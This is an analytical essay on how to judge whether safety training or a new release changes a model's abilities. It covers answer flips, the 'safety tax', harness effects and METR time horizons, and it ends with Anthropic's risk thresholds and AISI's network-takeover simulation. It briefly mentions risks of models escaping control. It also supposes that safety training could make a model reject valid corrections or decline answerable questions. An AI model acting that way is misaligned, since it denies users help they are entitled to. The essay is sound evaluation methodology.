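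The share of answers that change also determines how long a test needs to be. If training makes no difference to true accuracy, a non-inferiority test with an 80% chance of passing needs about

n = (L + G) × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

questions, with m as a fraction. For 14% changed answers, which is also the typical figure for compressed models on MMLU, Singh's counts are 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Singh presents these as giving an 80% chance of passing the full equivalence test, but the formula gives only about 60% for that. It gives 80% for the non-inferiority test, so the counts suit the question here. If training really costs 1 point, passing a 3-point margin takes 2,164 questions instead of 962.

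### What the flips mean

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call changed answers like the 70 in the example "flips". They found that compressed models stayed within 2 points of the original's accuracy while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. In Singh's larger collection, the median comparison had 12% flips and a net change of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

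A damaged model can gain almost as many correct answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model is usually less confident when it is wrong, so a small disturbance changes more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Also, when a wrong answer to a four-choice question changes, the new answer has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of being correct.

Some flips have nothing to do with training. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware, even at temperature zero. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) dealt with this noise by sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 questions. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points overall, and 79% of questions showed no reliable change. Over half the questions were so easy or so hard that accuracy on them had little room to change. Among the rest, accuracy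 rose on 34% and fell on 28%. Comparing a single answer per question at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

A count of flips therefore needs a baseline, such as the number between two runs of the starting model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example of reporting the limits of such an analysis. It concludes that training didn't change which questions its models could solve, but adds that the test could rule out only excess changes larger than about 2 to 3 percentage points. It also warns that the chance of solving a question may have changed even if the test found no change on it.

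### How much ability does safety training cost?

*SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models to be safe, defines the "safety tax" as the fall in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. The definition is sensible for true performance, but measured scores can miss a real fall or show one that didn't happen.

The term comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They finetuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. Responses in DirectRefusal consist of a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while those in SafeChain contain long reasoning. The table shows their results alongside those from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), which tests an unlearning method called PMC. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

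| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | s1.1-32B | Average of AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500 | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| SafeChain | s1.1-32B | Same average | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| PMC unlearning | Phi-1.5 | ARC-Easy | 76.2% | 68.9% |
| PMC unlearning | Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 71.5% | 69.3% |

DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut the model's reasoning score by about half. The score fell below 40.8%, which is what the ordinary Qwen model scored before reasoning training turned it into s1.1-32B. This loss exceeds any reasonable margin and is clear without elaborate statistics.

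SafeChain lowered scores less, but it also did less to reduce harmful answers, which remained at 30.8%. The average score fell by 7.1 points, and almost half of that came from AIME, where a 10-point drop is only three questions. The loss is probably real, though, because scores fell on all three tests. The model would still have passed Chen and colleagues' rule, because its intervals overlap the starting model's on each test (assuming the usual 198-question version of GPQA).

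The size of the drop also varied between models. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by one point and lowered the score of a model called LIMO32B by eight. LIMO32B did not become safer either, since its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

A model trained on short, fixed reasoning may start to reason too briefly about mathematics as well, in which case a better prompt could recover some of the lost score. But length can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

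The unlearning paper describes its losses as a "minor impact". That may be fair for Gemma-3-12B, whose ARC-Easy score rose slightly, but it is an odd description of a 7-point fall for Phi-1.5, when scores varied by only about half a point between training runs. Unlearning may not have caused all of that fall, though. The researchers first finetuned the models on the material they would later remove, and they note that this step can lower scores too. The "before" column shows scores from before both steps, so measuring the effect of unlearning alone would require scores from the checkpoint in between.

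### Did the tests cover the abilities most likely to suffer?

Huang and colleagues tested reasoning models on mathematics and science, where one would expect refusal training to do the most damage. Their results show that the loss of ability can be large, but not how much ability models lose on other tasks, such as translation or summarising.

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range, but their 300 MMLU questions were spread over 57 subjects. That is about five per subject, too few to reveal that a model had forgotten most of what it knew about law. An average can hide this kind of loss. Cacioli found that Llama got worse at physics between versions and Qwen got worse at law, although both improved overall. Harmon and colleagues found the most forgetting in culture and general knowledge, and less forgetting in larger models, so losses measured on small models may overstate the losses in large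 ones.

The way a test scores answers also matters. On MMLU, Chen and colleagues took the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything. A model could keep its score on such a test while its writing deteriorated. Unlearning can cause such damage. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that one method often left models repeating "wait" meaninglessly, and that methods which changed the model's parameters reduced general reasoning on every part of its test. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore supplements MMLU with a measure of repetition and a win rate against the original model. A win rate well below 50% is a useful warning that the model's answers have become worse.

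GSM8K and IFEval require the model to write, so Chen and colleagues' check would probably have caught a complete breakdown. They acknowledge that they measured only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so their methods "may harm unmeasured capabilities".

Which extra tests are most useful depends on what the training discourages. A model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents might also ignore legitimate ones, which could explain part of the IFEval loss after prompt-injection training. Training against sycophancy might make a model reject users' valid corrections, and training it to admit uncertainty might make it decline questions it could answer. A general benchmark would miss most of these side effects.

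Apparent losses need checking too. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code embedded their answers in Python or gave a number when the test wanted a letter. Their scores fell partly because the scoring software couldn't find the answers. This inconveniences users, but the models may still have the knowledge.

### Screening many methods, then testing one

A crude check is reasonable during a search. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and the three benchmarks had to run in minutes on one GPU after each one. The check was mainly meant to discard models that had become safe by becoming useless. Longer tests of every method would have used most of their computing time on candidates that nobody would deploy.

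A screening check is adequate if the conclusion claims no more than the check can show. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ran eight general benchmarks to check whether a collapse in ability explained its results on misaligned behaviour. It claims only that "catastrophic degradations" are not an obvious confounder, which is about what such a check can support.

The method chosen in the search needs a stricter test, which is practical because only one model has to be tested. Before looking at the results, researchers should set a margin for each ability, based on how much loss users would accept in return for the safety gain. They should also use questions that were not used in the screening. The model may have passed the screen by luck on those 200 prompts, and retesting it on the same ones would not rule that out.

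Even a full benchmark may have too few questions to rule out a small drop. If 14% of answers change but true accuracy doesn't, the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K give an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than 2.6 points. The 541 prompts in IFEval can do the same only for a margin of 4 points, so a stricter claim about instruction-following would need more prompts from elsewhere. If a model must pass three independent tests of different abilities, and an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each, it will pass all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 60% more questions per test.

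Someone should also read the questions that the model answered correctly before finetuning but incorrectly afterward. If 15 of the 40 such questions in the earlier example concerned drug doses, a hospital would have reason to worry even if the net change was within the margin.

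## What can a comparison with the previous model show?

When developers release a new model, they usually report its scores next to those of the model it replaces. This is the right comparison for a customer deciding whether to switch, who can act on the differences without knowing what caused them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 sped up every page of a web app in 39 of 40 attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 5, made smaller improvements that also changed how the app behaved. Opus 5.5 also costs 40% less to run on typical workloads.

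The comparison shows much less about why the scores differ. Between two releases, a developer may change the pretraining data, the model's size, the finetuning and the tools the model can use. Unlike a finetuned model and its starting model, two successive releases may share none of these, so researchers can't attribute the difference in scores to one training intervention.

For example, Claude Opus 5 was weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to vetted users with looser safeguards, and to everyone else as Fable 5, with stricter ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes the gap partly to Anthropic's deliberate choice not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and suspects that the model's smaller size also contributed. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing the two models can't separate them. Doing so would require a third model that differs from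 Opus 5 only in size or only in training.

The effect of tools is easier to isolate, because testers can give the old model the same tools. Suppose an old model scores 60% and its successor, released with a search tool, scores 72%. If the old model scores 69% with that tool, most of the 12-point gain came from the tool.

### Small losses that add up

Developers who compare each release only with the last one can miss a steady decline. For example, if a developer accepts any release that loses no more than 2 points on a test, and every release loses 1, then every release is accepted while the total loss grows.

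| Release | Score | Change from previous release | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | – | – |
| 1 | 84% | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 83% | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 82% | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | 75% | −1 | −10 |

All ten releases pass, although the last makes two thirds more errors than the original. The rule would have allowed a total loss of 20 points over the ten releases. If the developer had applied the same 2-point limit to the change from the original, the third release would have failed.

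Percentages and win rates hide the decline in the same way. If each release retains 99% of its predecessor's score, the tenth retains about 90% of the original score. If each release wins 48% of comparisons with its predecessor, nearly a tie, then under the Bradley–Terry model the tenth would win only 31% of comparisons with the original.

Changes add up like this only when they mostly go in one direction. If each release were equally likely to gain or lose a point, the tenth would typically be about 3 points from where the series began. Steady losses are more likely in abilities that nobody is trying to improve. For instance, a developer who optimises every release for coding might make the model's poetry a little worse each time.

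Comparing against the original model also makes the loss easier to detect. On a 500-question test, a 1-point loss is well within the noise. Suppose, though, that over ten releases 20% of answers went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the total change is then −14.7 to −5.3 points, so the same test shows a clear loss.

On a test with an answer key, the developer only needs to keep the questions and the scoring fixed. For tasks that need a judge, the developer can store the old model's answers and have the current judge compare them with the new model's. A permanent reference becomes less useful over time, because the questions may leak into training data and the old model eventually becomes too weak for comparisons with it to distinguish newer releases. The developer can then add a newer reference, but should test at least one release against both so that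 old and new results can be compared.

Verbal ratings can drift too. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, meaning the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour, as "very low". On 1 September, it raised its rating to "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released.) Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said the risk remained low. The first card states the change openly, but a reader who compared only the ratings in the two September cards would see "low" both times.

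A rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) called the model's alignment risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

### When the test changes between releases

A fixed reference works only if the test stays the same as well. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explained how a mistake in its analysis had distorted one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR fits the curve

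P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time that the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The software that fitted this curve also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the estimated horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

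The correction changes comparisons because it affects models unevenly. Suppose METR had published horizons of 4 hours for an old model and 10 hours for a new one, and the correction cuts only the new model's, to 8 hours. The new model's horizon then falls from 2.5 times the old one's to twice. If the correction had cut both by 20%, the ratio would have stayed the same. Mixing corrected and uncorrected figures can also reverse a ranking. A third model with a correct horizon of 9 hours would rank below the new model if compared with its published 10 hours, but above it if compared with its corrected 8.

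METR had kept the results of each model's attempts, so it could correct the whole series without rerunning any models. Changing the tasks takes more work. METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists horizons from the two versions separately, so readers are less likely to mistake a change in the test for a change in ability.

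The software around a model can matter more than either of these changes. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A test harness is the program that passes each game to the model, sends the model's moves back to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

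| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the predecessor's score came from the Standard harness, and TNW's own coverage had also mistakenly compared the two scores. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 54.9 points higher. The other 37.2 points of the reported difference came from changing Astra's harness.

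Sol's score with the Provider Adapter is missing, but it would probably be much higher than 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when OpenAI's own harness let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would score about 23%, and the gain from Sol to Astra would be roughly 77 points. This is a rough guess, because the harnesses may differ in other ways. Astra is far better than Sol in all of these comparisons, but the size of the improvement depends on the harness.

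According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled. For successive models from one company, the most useful report would give both models' scores on both harnesses, since a shared harness can still suit one model better than the other.

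Smaller changes can reverse a close ranking. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right. Both models scored well above the expert average of 0.221 on either version.

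### Similar to a model that passed

Developers also compare models to judge whether a new one is dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines several thresholds by what a model could do in the world. A model has CB-2 capabilities, for example, if it can do the work of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons.

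Knowing that a new model is similar to its predecessor can't settle whether it has crossed such a threshold. If the predecessor's ability is a and the new model's is at most d higher, the new model is below a threshold T as long as

a + d < T.

Comparing the models gives only the difference between them, d. To conclude that the new model is safe, the developer also needs a direct estimate of how far below the threshold the predecessor was. Without that estimate, two similar models could both be safely below the threshold or could both have crossed it.

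A small improvement can also matter more on a long task than on a benchmark of short ones. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model succeeds at each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 95% per step, it completes the attack 19% of the time, and at 97%, 38% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would put the two models only two percentage points apart, although one completes the whole attack about twice as often.

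Price also matters. Thezvi accepts the argument that Opus 5 could be cleared because it was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, provided Anthropic has checked that the conclusion still holds for a faster model at half the price. At half the price, an attacker with a fixed budget could run twice as many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, doubling the attempts from ten to twenty raises the chance of at least one success from 65% to 88%.

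In its cards, Anthropic compares new models with earlier ones and also assesses them against direct criteria. It judged Mythos 5.1 modestly better than Mythos 5 but short of CB-2, because its new ideas were weak, its strategic judgment and calibration were poor, and it made mistakes that only experts could catch. Anthropic then found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of those weaknesses. Two modest steps could add up to a large one, so the argument that a model falls short of CB-2 is strongest where Anthropic identifies specific weaknesses that would keep the model from replacing an expert and tests whether they remain.

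The experts' ratings show how hard that is to measure. In tests of Mythos 5.1, specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4. The scale compares the model's help with what people can do, as the threshold requires, but with so few raters, one harsh or generous rater can shift the result.

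### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also uses a direct standard, which is whether a model could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI.

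A twofold acceleration is a relative measure, so it needs a fixed baseline. If five successive models each sped up research by 15% over the one before, each step would look small, but together they would double the pace (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). The natural baseline is how fast research would have gone without AI, but nobody can observe that directly.

Researchers also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Suppose progress is now 2.4 times as fast as in a baseline year. If extra staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.5, AI accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6, which is well below the threshold. If they account for a factor of only 1.2, AI accounts for a factor of exactly 2. Two reasonable estimates for the same year could therefore lead to opposite decisions.

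Requiring a "sustained" speed-up prevents one unusually productive month from triggering the threshold, but it also adds a delay, because it takes time to see whether a speed-up lasts. On the day of a release, the records mostly reflect what earlier models contributed.

METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release. It asked separately whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access to the model over ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own conclusion, which is weaker than confirmation because METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also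 review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

Thresholds can change between releases too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and new chemical or biological weapons. When two models fall below "the threshold", readers should check that both were measured against the same one.

### Deciding when to test again

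Comparing a new model with an earlier one can reduce the need for thorough safety testing, which takes experts, time and money. For Mythos 5.1, the tests included panels of biological and chemical specialists and an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to develop a defence against an engineered crop disease. If a new model is no more capable than one that has already had such tests, repeating them all is unlikely to change the conclusion. Anthropic says it may skip the most demanding tests for models that don't advance the frontier of capability. These include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

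An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, formally required this kind of comparison. Anthropic had to do a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. That meant either at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in finetuning and elicitation. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the computing power.

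Comparing each model with the last fully tested one kept small steps from accumulating unnoticed. Suppose each release has 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. No release comes close to a fourfold increase over its predecessor, but the third release after the last fully tested model has 5.8 times that model's effective compute, so it needs a new assessment. Before that release becomes the new reference, the assessment checks directly whether it has reached the threshold. The trigger is the weak point, because a model could gain a dangerous skill without a fourfold increase in effective compute, and an assessment under the six-month rule would find it only later.

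METR used a similar argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. For the new model, it checked for risk-critical changes to the architecture, the training incentives or the actions available to the model, and found none. It also measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The comparison supports METR's conclusion because METR had assessed the earlier models and made both of these checks on the new one.

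A single old model can also serve as a fixed threshold for deciding which later models a commitment covers. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions a commitment covering "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". As capabilities improve, almost every new model will exceed Opus 4.5, so coverage will depend largely on which models count as "frontier". Anthropic originally left that word out of the Opus 4.6 card, then added it to match the wording of the commitment.

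More often, Anthropic compares a new model with its most capable existing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The most capable model is a better safety reference than the last Opus model, which might be much weaker than a model Anthropic had already tested. But this comparison covers only capability, and a model can behave worse without being more capable. Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier either, yet Anthropic judged its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

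### Scales that don't depend on the last model

Some evaluators use scales that they can apply to every release without comparing it with an earlier model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has models attack a simulated corporate network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. The number of steps a model completes shows how far it got towards a takeover, and completing all 32 shows that it can link many separate skills into one attack.

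The steps aren't equally difficult, though, so moving from step 8 to step 16 may be a much smaller advance than moving from 16 to 18. An average can also hide whether a model ever finishes. A model that always stops at step 16 and a model that finishes half the time and fails immediately the other half both average 16 steps, but only the second can take over the network. The score also depends on how long the testers let the model work. Once models finish reliably, the range can't measure further progress. Success in a simulation also doesn't show that a model could beat defenders who notice the attack and respond.

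METR's time horizons cover a wider range of tasks and are tied to human work. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. People often misread the horizon as how long a model can work independently, a reading that METR (2026) corrects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

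The scale becomes unreliable near its upper end. In METR's January version, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people, and the other times were estimated. No task took more than 30 hours. Confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

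A better model can receive a lower time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. Someone comparing two releases by their horizons alone could therefore mistake an improvement for a decline. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

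Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks and can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

If models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. Schools use the same idea to compare pupils who sat different exams with some questions in common. The index also allows for benchmarks that are nearly solved. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, raising a model's ability from 140 to 150 lifts its expected score from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 160 to 170 adds only 7 percentage points, but the index counts both as gains of 10.

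These points don't correspond to any particular task, so you can't tell from a score of 160 alone whether a model can run a cyberattack. The estimates also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and adding new ones can change older models' scores. If developers tested their models with different harnesses, those differences affect the index too.

A single score can also hide a difference in the ability that matters most. According to thezvi, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's own version of the index and Fable 5 scored 161. But thezvi judged that Opus 5 couldn't chain exploits together as Mythos 5 could, and Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with looser safeguards. Opus 5 was therefore weaker at the attacks that worried Anthropic most, despite its slightly higher score.
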